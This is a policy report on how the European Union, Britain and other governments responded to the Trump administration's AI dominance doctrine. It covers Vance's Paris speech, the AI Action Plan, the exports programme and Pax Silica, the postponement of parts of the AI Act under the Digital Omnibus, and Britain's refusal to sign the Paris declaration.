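# How foreign governments responded to the US AI dominance doctrine

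## What the United States asked of other governments

In 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump told other countries that the United States would lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), that they should adopt American systems, and that their governments should not regulate heavily. The name "AI dominance doctrine" matches the administration's own language. Its online summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, the strategy it issued that July, begins with the statement that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The European Union, Britain and China each had to decide how to respond, as did the many smaller states that both Washington and Beijing were courting.

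The doctrine replaced a more restrictive policy. President Joe Biden's administration relied heavily on controlling exports of advanced AI chips, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). In January 2025, days before leaving office, it proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of rules on access to computing power around the world, and allies and partners objected. Trump rescinded the framework, announced large AI deals with Gulf states and turned to promoting American technology abroad. His administration kept export controls but aimed them at adversaries and wanted allies to adopt similar ones.

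### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the first full statement of the policy on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted with Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which had been the title of an earlier conference, held in Britain in 2023. He made four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and the technology should create jobs for American workers, a point meant mostly for listeners in the United States.

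Vance said the United States was ahead in AI and that the administration "plans to keep it that way". He said the country had every part of the AI stack, the layers of technology that run from chips through models to applications, and that the administration would ensure companies built the most powerful systems in the United States with American chips. He also said America did not want to act alone and hoped to work with every country in the room. But he said the trust needed for such cooperation required international rules that foster AI instead of strangling it, and he asked "our European friends, in particular" to view the technology with more optimism.

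Vance credited the open regulatory environment in the United States for the country's likely share of AI spending, which he put at more than half of the roughly $700 billion that forecasters expected the world to spend in 2028. He argued that the companies asking most insistently for safety rules are very often the ones that already dominate the market, so a government should check whether a proposed rule serves the public or the incumbent. He compared AI with the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and warned that no such industrial revolution would come if overregulation frightened innovators away from risk. The future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, he said, not by "hand-wringing about safety". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) approvingly quotes his remark at the end of the speech that he did not mean that all safety concerns "go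 out the window".

Vance presented some of this as advice, inviting other governments to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". But he also said the administration was troubled by reports that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that "America cannot and will not accept that". Roll Call's transcript shows that he then went straight on to criticize two European laws. He said the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, made American companies police "so-called misinformation". He also said the cost of complying with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, had driven some smaller firms to block European users altogether. Both laws are separate from the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, in force since August 2024, so his complaint extended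 well beyond AI rules to Europe's treatment of American technology companies in general. He did not mention a specific penalty.

Vance's last message to foreign governments concerned suppliers. He said hostile adversaries had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and that the United States would work with allies to keep advanced capabilities out of their hands. He then warned against buying from authoritarian states, citing the cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment that he said they subsidise and export, and that his audience would recognise. He said partnering with such a regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" intent on digging into its information infrastructure. For deals that seemed too good to be true, he cited the Silicon Valley adage that whoever isn't paying for the product is the product. He named no country in this passage, though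 Chinese companies sell cameras and 5G equipment all over the world.

The United States also did not sign the summit's closing statement. The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed this Paris declaration, a non-binding text on inclusive and sustainable AI.

### The international part of the Action Plan

Vance had mentioned in Paris that the administration was preparing an action plan. The White House published it on 23 July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The first two of its three pillars cover domestic innovation and infrastructure. The third covers diplomacy and security, and turns the themes of Vance's speech into instructions for government departments.

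The plan's starting point is that the United States should export every layer of the AI stack, from chips and models to finished applications, along with its technical standards, to any country "willing to join America's AI alliance". The reasoning is that if American companies do not meet these countries' demand, the countries will buy from America's rivals and come to depend on them, which the White House describes as an "unforced error". Because sales abroad are therefore seen as a security measure as well as business, the plan assigns diplomats and public lenders to help close deals. A country that adopts American technical standards also becomes an easier market for later American products.

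The plan also addresses international bodies that write rules and principles for AI, including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union. It says that too much of their work on AI has favoured burdensome regulation, or vague codes of conduct that promote a cultural agenda at odds with American values, or has been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directs the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in these bodies to press for approaches that promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". Because the plan combines its objection to China's role with an objection to regulation, its criticism also applies to allies that favour UN-style principles for their own reasons.

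The third pillar's strongest language is about export controls. Allies should follow American controls on sensitive technology and should not "backfill" by selling an adversary what American firms may not. If allies backfill, the White House proposes to use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. It also wants allies to keep adversaries from supplying the allies' defence industries. It prefers agreements among small groups of countries to relying solely on treaty bodies with many members.

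This pillar treats safety as a matter of national security. The plan directs government evaluators to test whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to examine adversaries' models for backdoors.

### The American AI Exports Program

On the same day as the plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated aims were to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI. The International Trade Administration published the detailed rules in April 2026 in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

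Companies must apply as a consortium led by an American company whose main place of business is in the United States. Each consortium must cover five layers: hardware and cloud infrastructure, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. It must name a target market but does not need to have a buyer, because the programme aims to assemble ready-made packages that American officials can show to foreign governments and companies. The Commerce Department treats a proposal as stronger where the buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

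The rules on origin vary by layer. For hardware, Commerce presumes that a package qualifies if at least 51 per cent of its value is American, and a consortium must disclose any products from suppliers in countries of concern. The rule for models is stricter and requires Americans to own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that holds the rights. However, a consortium may offer an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, from a French developer, for example, if a qualifying American-controlled company deploys, secures and supports it. Commerce will reject any consortium whose package includes an open-weight model from a developer in China or another country of concern, even if an American firm would host it. Companies from those countries also may not join a consortium as members, subcontractors or local partners. The eligibility rules apply to sellers and do not require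 buyers to remove Chinese systems they already use.

The United States makes one concession to governments that want their own AI industry. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply most of the hardware layer or provide the models as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its home country. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, presented the idea at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

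A chosen package may receive introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders. The International Trade Administration says it guarantees none of this help, nor that a licence will be approved. Consortia filed 78 applications by the end of June, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce picked 33 in November. By then the scheme also had a second name, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Applications for particular deals abroad, as opposed to standing packages, were to open on 30 November, according to a newswire item in Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). Any effect on what foreign governments buy is yet to come.

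### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

Besides selling to other countries through the exports programme, the United States enlists them as suppliers and investors through Pax Silica. This US-led coalition aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg and representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain signed its declaration on 12 December 2025, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed within weeks (Hudson Institute, 2026).

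The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a non-binding statement of shared beliefs and intentions. Its signatories affirm that a reliable supply chain is "indispensable to our mutual economic security" and that AI is reorganising the world economy. Evertiq's *US launches "Pax Silica" initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) reports that they also pledge to reduce coercive dependencies, invest jointly and respond to "non-market practices". In remarks published by New India Abroad, Helberg explained the reasoning behind the declaration by saying that "dependency is vulnerability". He described the aim as outcompeting coercive systems "without becoming them".

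Membership of Pax Silica grew quickly. Helberg announced nine new parties at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The list that the State Department published the next day had ten new countries, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That made 24 signatories. Italy joined in July, and in August the think tank ITIF (2026) counted 25. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, so the totals seem to differ mainly over whether to include those two. Canada and Mexico are not members. In August the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods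 With Allies* (2026).

The June summit also produced the AI Opportunity Statement, whose name recalls Vance's phrase in Paris. According to MLex's summary, its signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI. The United States and 34 other countries signed it. The Pax Silica declaration, a separate document, has 25 signatories, so at least ten governments endorsed the American position on regulation without having joined the supply-chain coalition.

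### Three requests

The speech, the plan and the later programmes together contain three requests, which differ in how firmly the administration made them and in the possible consequences of refusing.

The first request is to regulate American companies lightly. Vance recommended the American approach to regulation in general and left the choice to each country, but he said the United States would not accept new burdens on American firms. A government could therefore satisfy his demand by sparing American companies and still regulate its own. The AI Opportunity Statement contains the milder version, the general recommendation.

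The second request is to buy American technology. To encourage this, the administration offers packages ready for delivery, diplomatic help, and perhaps finance and a quicker export licence. In an April 2026 statement from the International Trade Administration, the Commerce official William Kimmitt said he hoped the world's next AI infrastructure would rest on "American technology, standards, and values". Under the exports programme, a country that declines loses the help but faces no other penalty.

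The third request is to keep out of Chinese-led arrangements, and its terms are the least settled. Vance warned against authoritarian suppliers, and the Action Plan threatens allies who sell adversaries what American controls forbid, but neither told governments to stay out of any particular organisation. Pax Silica doesn't either. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* says it aims to build an economic order rather than simply tell partners not to do business with Beijing, but adds that this stance may change because opinions on China vary within the administration. The request became more direct once China had its own body to offer, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and American officials drafted a letter telling partners to choose.

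A government can grant any one of these requests and refuse the rest. For example, it can use American chips in its data centres while fining an American platform under its own law and sending a delegation to Shanghai, where WAICO is based.

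## The European Union: defending the AI Act while postponing parts of it

The American request for light regulation mainly affected the EU, which had already passed the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes the Act as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. Its requirements are stricter for riskier uses. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases. Some of the systems it classes as high-risk are tools for sensitive decisions, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit or marking exams. Others are AI components in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys. Before selling a high-risk system, its developer must assess the risks, use good data, keep logs, write detailed documentation and provide for human oversight. The Act has lighter rules for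 chatbots and image generators, which must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine or machine-made content. Most other AI, such as spam filters, faces no new rules.

Developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, they must document their models, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act covers any company that puts a system or model on the European market, including companies based in the United States.

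### Von der Leyen and Macron in Paris

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2025) made the EU's case in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, on the same day that Vance made the American one. She rejected the claim, which she said she often heard, that Europe was late to the race. In her view the race had only begun, and leadership was "still up for grabs". Instead of copying others, she said, Europe should concentrate on using AI in industry, where it has manufacturing data and know-how that others lack, and on open-source models and shared research.

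Von der Leyen defended the AI Act in only a few sentences, mostly on business grounds. She said that the Act gives 450 million people one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, that AI needs public confidence, and that safety is in companies' own interest. This was a fair answer to Vance in his own terms, since a company selling across Europe might well prefer one demanding law to 27 different ones. But she immediately added that the EU had to make things easier and cut red tape, "and we will".

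The rest of the speech was largely about money. Von der Leyen said the EU was investing €10 billion in 12 "AI factories", public supercomputers that start-ups and scientists can use, and planned larger "gigafactories" for training very large models. She also announced €50 billion to add to the €150 billion pledged by a group called the European AI Champions Initiative, so three quarters of the headline €200 billion did not come from the EU. *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure* (Birchard, 2025) found the plan thin on detail.

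The evening before, President Macron (2025) had gone further on deregulation in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*. He promised that France and Europe would simplify their rules, and said it was clear that "we have to synchronize with the rest of the world". He wanted to handle data centres and approvals for bringing AI to market the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral, with streamlined procedures, one person in charge and a fixed deadline. He announced €109 billion of private investment in France. He urged European companies to "buy European", which is hard to reconcile with the American request that other countries buy American, though he said he welcomed American and Asian partners.

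Macron sounded different after Vance spoke. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, which *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron* (Oman Observer, 2025) called an apparent rebuff. In his closing address he again favoured cutting red tape but argued that people would reject AI they could not trust, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). The two positions are compatible, and by the end of the summit both leaders had said they wanted to keep the Act and make it lighter.

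### American objections and the Commission's answers

Much of the American anger at European technology law had little to do with AI. The two laws that Vance named in Paris govern online content and privacy. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* noted that the EU had already found fault with X under the content law. X is owned by Elon Musk, who was then a Trump ally with a post in the administration. Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) mentions a series of letters about free speech from Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, and Trump's remark at Davos in January 2025 that EU technology rules were "a form of taxation". Trump had been complaining about fines on American companies, which cannot have been imposed under the AI Act because no part of it applied until February.

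The clearest case of US pressure on the AI Act itself came in April 2025, over a draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models that the Commission had asked independent experts to write. The code is voluntary, but it shows developers how to comply with the Act, and those who ignore it can expect closer scrutiny. Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had sent the Commission and several European governments a letter opposing the draft as excessively burdensome. The letter is not public, but a person familiar with it said the US also asked the EU to pause the Act's entire phased introduction until it had addressed American concerns. The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter. Agence Europe reported the Commission's response under the headline *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*.

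American companies were pressing too. Meta's head of global policy had said in February that the company would not sign the code, according to Euronews (2025). In March, members of the European Parliament who had helped write the Act warned that the Commission might weaken its rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration, Fortune (2025) reported. The experts then missed their 2 May deadline. A Commission official told Euronews they were late because many participants had asked for more time to comment.

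The final code came out on 10 July 2025. Thirteen experts wrote it with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners, and it covers transparency, copyright and safety, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2025). The legal duties it explains took effect on 2 August, as planned. So the United States failed to stop the code, but it is harder to tell whether lobbying softened it. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which argued that lobbying had weakened the code. However, the group was judging drafts, and publishers and other copyright holders were attacking the same drafts from the opposite side to the technology companies.

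Calls for delay had meanwhile spread to Europeans. On 3 July nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier refused the next day, pointing to deadlines fixed in law. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," he said, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reported that in September a Commission official told a parliamentary committee that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table, wording that left some room for a partial delay.

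Trade concerns influenced the EU's approach throughout. In February 2025, with Trump threatening tariffs on European goods, Brussels' first priority was to avoid a trade war, according to Birchard. Some officials admitted privately to Birchard that being kind to big technology companies might win favour in Washington. Others saw the same companies as a possible target for retaliation, since the EU could restrict trade in services. In November, Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) reported that the US administration had warned against measures likely to provoke trade tensions. Citing the Financial Times, it quoted a senior EU official who said the EU had been "engaging" with Washington on adjustments to the AI Act and other digital laws. The Commission published its Digital Omnibus proposal on 19 November.

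### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Critics took it as proof that Europe was caving in to Big Tech, Reuters (2026) reported. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the member states on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. The dates are now as follows.

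| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on sale |
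| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay is 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 for products. Some companies benefit further because the Act exempts any high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in October 2027 may therefore never have to meet those duties, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the start. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were already on the market.

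Other changes permanently reduced the Act's requirements. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure it. The definition of a safety component is narrower, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as high-risk on that ground. Machinery moves to its own safety law, though the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. Mid-sized companies get some of the relief that small ones already had.

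The Omnibus made the Act stricter in two ways. Its new ban on sexual images applies even to developers that never intended such use, if the misuse is foreseeable and their safeguards are inadequate. The Omnibus also expanded the role of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, which now oversees many systems built on general-purpose models. The office can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover.

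The Omnibus also left in place the rules that American developers of large models had most reason to dislike. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand their technical documents, test their models, require changes and issue fines, which according to Bloomberg can reach 3 per cent of annual sales. By early December it had held these powers for only four months, so the EU has had little time to show through enforcement how firmly it will defend the Act.

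### Did Washington cause the delay?

The evidence for American influence is what Washington asked for and when the Commission moved. The April letter requested a pause, the Commission refused one in July, and by November it was proposing a partial pause after talks with the Trump administration. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) reported "intense pressure" from technology companies and the US government, and *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) reported much the same. But these accounts and the Reuters one all rely on a single Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence. The official's word "engaging" shows that the two sides discussed the Act, but not that the Commission would otherwise have kept to the timetable.

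The Commission blames the postponement on missing technical standards. Duties for high-risk systems, such as "adequate risk assessment", are vague, so companies rely on detailed standards to know what would satisfy a regulator. A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023 and wanted them by August 2025, but they were not delivered in time. The European Union adds in the recitals to the final law that member states were slow to set up the national authorities that would supervise the rules.

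The absence of Washington from the official reasons proves little, because officials would hardly have cited American pressure in a recital. But the deadline was indeed missed, and that fits what the Omnibus did. The Commission postponed the duties that depended on the missing standards and kept those for general-purpose models, which had their code of practice, in force. The missed deadline also helps explain why the Commission changed its position between July and November, since it fell between the two. It is only a partial explanation, because the Commission was still revising its request to the standards bodies in June 2025 and must have had a fair idea in July that finished standards would not appear in August.

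The permanent changes, such as the weaker duty on staff training, more likely came from concern about competitiveness, since standards do not explain them. That concern predates Vance's speech. GZERO Media dates France's turn towards business-friendly AI rules to late 2023. In 2024, according to Birchard, the Brussels lobby group Digital Europe was already warning that complex regulation drove European companies to other markets. On 10 February 2025, the day before Vance spoke, Macron promised to simplify the rules.

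European companies then asked for a delay themselves. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* lists Mistral, the French AI developer, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, alongside Alphabet and Meta. TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years* attributes the July letter to the EU AI Champions, apparently the same group whose €150 billion von der Leyen had welcomed in Paris. If so, the investors behind most of her headline figure were also asking her to suspend the law, and their request may have influenced Brussels at least as much as a letter from the US Mission. Governments sought a delay too. Poland drafted proposals that included a possible law to stop the clock. American AI policy can't explain the origin of that device, which the EU had already used to postpone rules on companies' sustainability reporting, according to the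 law firm Pinsent Masons (2025).

The United States wanted the EU to withdraw the code and suspend the whole Act, and the EU did neither. European chief executives asked for a two-year delay to the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They got 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems and nothing for general-purpose models. The delay also helps American companies, which sell hiring and credit software in Europe, but if the EU had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would probably have started with the rules for large models.

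On this evidence, the EU would probably have delayed the high-risk rules without any American demand, because by late 2025 the Commission had no standards to offer and large European companies and some governments wanted more time. American pressure made the delay easier and may have affected its timing or breadth, and the talks that the EU official mentioned may have mattered more than the public record suggests. The United States also had an effect that did not depend on demands. When Trump scrapped the previous administration's AI safeguards, European leaders feared that their own companies would fall further behind, and Gulf Times already described the resulting pressure for lighter rules in its report on Macron's speech of 10 February. If that counts as American influence, the United States had a larger part in the delay.

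### Joining Pax Silica while seeking independence

The EU was more accommodating on supply chains than on regulation. On 3 June 2026 the member states' ambassadors authorised the Commission without discussion to join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). A Commission official flew to the United States to sign the declaration before the coalition's summit on 25 June, the spokesman Regnier confirmed in Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). Germany, the Netherlands and Greece also joined. *EU Policy Brief* (2026), from the chip industry's trade association SEMI Europe, lists their accession alongside the member states' final approval of the EU-US trade deal the same month.

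The ambassadors' quick approval followed some hard bargaining. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, France and other countries had wanted the Commission to spell out how the coalition would work and to confirm that the member states would steer Europe's part in it, and the Commission gave them guarantees. France had called the pact "colonisation", according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*.

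The decision was awkward because the Commission presented a package on "technological sovereignty" the same day the ambassadors gave their approval. The package was meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers, including American ones. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) denies any contradiction. It argues that working with trusted partners strengthens Europe's own technology industry, and it points to a second Chips Act, part of the sovereignty package, meant to make Europe's chip supply more resilient. The argument is partly right, since Europe cannot soon produce all the chips and minerals it needs, and a reliable foreign supply is better than a fragile one. But Europe would still depend on its allies for that supply, and Pax Silica does nothing by itself to reduce Europe's need for American technology.

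Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects to the procedure because the European Parliament held no debate before the authorisation and the Commission published no assessment of the likely effects. The word "binding" in the title overstates the legal position, since the declaration is non-binding and the EU did not have to change the AI Act to sign it. The complaint about scrutiny is stronger, because Parliament had voted on every change in the Omnibus, down to the definition of a safety component, but had no comparable say over joining an American coalition.

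In July the Commission followed with an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The Commission says it will pay for more capacity in Europe to test AI models before they reach the market, and expects that capacity to be working by 2027. It will also work with the EU's cybersecurity agency to draw up a blueprint for securing access to advanced AI systems for cyber defence, and to set up a platform where hospitals, banks, energy companies and public bodies can try such systems safely.

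## Britain: the refusal to sign at Paris and its reasons

When the Paris summit opened, Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act to defend. Keir Starmer's Labour government had promised an AI law in July 2024 but had not introduced a bill. Its first public choice between the American and European positions therefore came at the summit, where it joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing statement.

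### What the Paris declaration contained

The French presidency published the declaration on 11 February 2025. The English text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), sets six priorities: widening access to AI; making it open, ethical and safe; encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration; improving work; making AI environmentally sustainable; and coordinating international governance.

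Few practical commitments followed. Nine countries, including France, India and Kenya, launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and wanted a network of similar bodies to study AI's effect on jobs. Participants also reaffirmed a commitment to start a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. The text does not oblige any government to pass a law or spend a particular sum.

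Counts of signatories differ because the French presidency issued more than one list. The English list has 73 entries and includes organisations, such as the company Hugging Face, alongside states. It also names Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. The French list, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has 60 entries, made up of 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. China and India signed, as did every G7 member except the United States and Britain.

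### Britain's explanation

Starmer sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, to Paris instead of going himself. While talks were still under way, Starmer's spokesman said only that Britain signed what was in its national interest, according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*. Later that day, Downing Street said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security, as LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported. A spokesman denied any link with the American refusal, saying the decision was "about our own national interest."

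The government also said that it agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, but did not name them, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The sustainability agreement may have been the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which ten countries joined that day, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Signing any sustainability agreement suggests that Britain did not share every American objection, since the United States had reportedly complained about the words "sustainable and inclusive AI".

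Five months later Lord Effingham asked in the House of Lords why Britain had not signed. Baroness Twycross (2025), the minister who replied, repeated the two reasons almost word for word in a letter of 24 July and gave no example of what the declaration should have contained.

Both complaints have some basis in the text. On governance, the signatories "take notes" of discussions in existing international bodies and hope that these will not duplicate one another, but they do not say which body should do what. On security, they do not mention AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons, and a footnote limits the text to civil uses. However, according to the same footnote, earlier summits had taken the same approach, and Britain had hosted the first of them at Bletchley Park in 2023. Australia, Canada and New Zealand, Britain's and the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance,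 signed, so they evidently did not consider the gap on security serious enough to refuse.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The fact-checking charity Full Fact published *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), in which its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said the refusal could undercut Britain's "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI. He wanted the government to do more about AI-generated misinformation, on which the Paris signatories had promised further work.

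### Alignment with Washington or domestic policy

*Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, attributed the refusal to "strategic alignment with the US" and to an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Trade gave Britain a reason to want alignment. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC reported that Britain would not immediately retaliate because it was trying to stay on good terms with both Washington and the EU. Tim Flagg, head of the trade body UKAI, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with "our US partners".

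Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, an analysis published by Queen Mary University of London, called the tariff explanation "undeniably convenient" and looked for causes at home. They argued that British governments had long alternated between promoting AI for growth and managing its risks. Theresa May's government had emphasised growth in 2017, Rishi Sunak's had moved towards caution, and Starmer's was moving back towards growth. Their best evidence is the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which Kyle commissioned in the government's first months, before Trump returned to office. Published in January 2025, it treated lighter regulation as one of Britain's advantages. Ministers were also telling regulators in general to do more for growth, and had forced out the chair of the competition authority.

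This evidence shows that Britain did not need Vance to persuade it to regulate lightly. It explains the refusal less well, because the declaration did not require heavier regulation, and France wrote it while Macron was also courting investors and promising simpler rules. The domestic explanation also doesn't fit well with Downing Street's complaint that the declaration did too little on security, not that it would hold back growth.

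Vance's speech is unlikely to have decided whether Britain signed, because Britain probably had time to form its own view beforehand. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments had the text by 7 February, four days before the speech, and Downing Street said it had worked with the French throughout. But American officials had reportedly raised objections to the wording before the summit ended, so Britain may also have known that it would not be refusing alone.

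### The New Delhi declaration as a test

A year later Britain endorsed a similar text, the closing declaration of the next summit, held in India in February 2026. The United States and China endorsed it too. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had done so. Three more countries followed within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Like the Paris declaration, it is non-binding, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as stronger on investment than on binding commitments.

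The text that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted covers much of the same ground as the Paris declaration, but in weaker terms.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | Start a UN dialogue and scientific panel; coordinate existing efforts | No equivalent; cooperation "respecting national sovereignty" |
| Safety and security | Build on the Bletchley and Seoul safety summits; address risks to information | Recognise the importance of secure systems and "industry-led voluntary measures" |
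| Human rights | AI should be "human rights based" | No mention |
| Market concentration | Avoid it | No mention |
| Environment | Make AI "sustainable for people and the planet" | Develop energy-efficient systems |

By the two tests Britain gave for refusing to sign at Paris, it should have refused again at New Delhi. The New Delhi text is no clearer on global governance than the Paris one, because it hardly deals with the subject. It has a paragraph on secure AI, but nothing on national security beyond a remark that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. In most sections, the endorsers merely "take note of" a voluntary charter, platform or set of principles.

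Britain's consistency can be partly defended, since a government might reasonably ask for more clarity from a text that proposes new work on global governance than from one that leaves governance alone. Britain may also have had its own reasons for pleasing India, the host at New Delhi. Even so, the comparison suggests that the gaps on security and governance were not enough by themselves to make Britain refuse. The New Delhi text had dropped much of what the Trump administration disliked, and the United States endorsed it, so Britain no longer had to choose between Washington and its other partners.

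None of this shows that Washington asked Britain not to sign in Paris. Most likely, ministers had mild objections of their own and decided to act on them because the United States had refused to sign. If the United States had signed, Britain probably would have too.

### British policy towards Washington after Paris

On 14 February 2025, three days after the refusal, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would set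 up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

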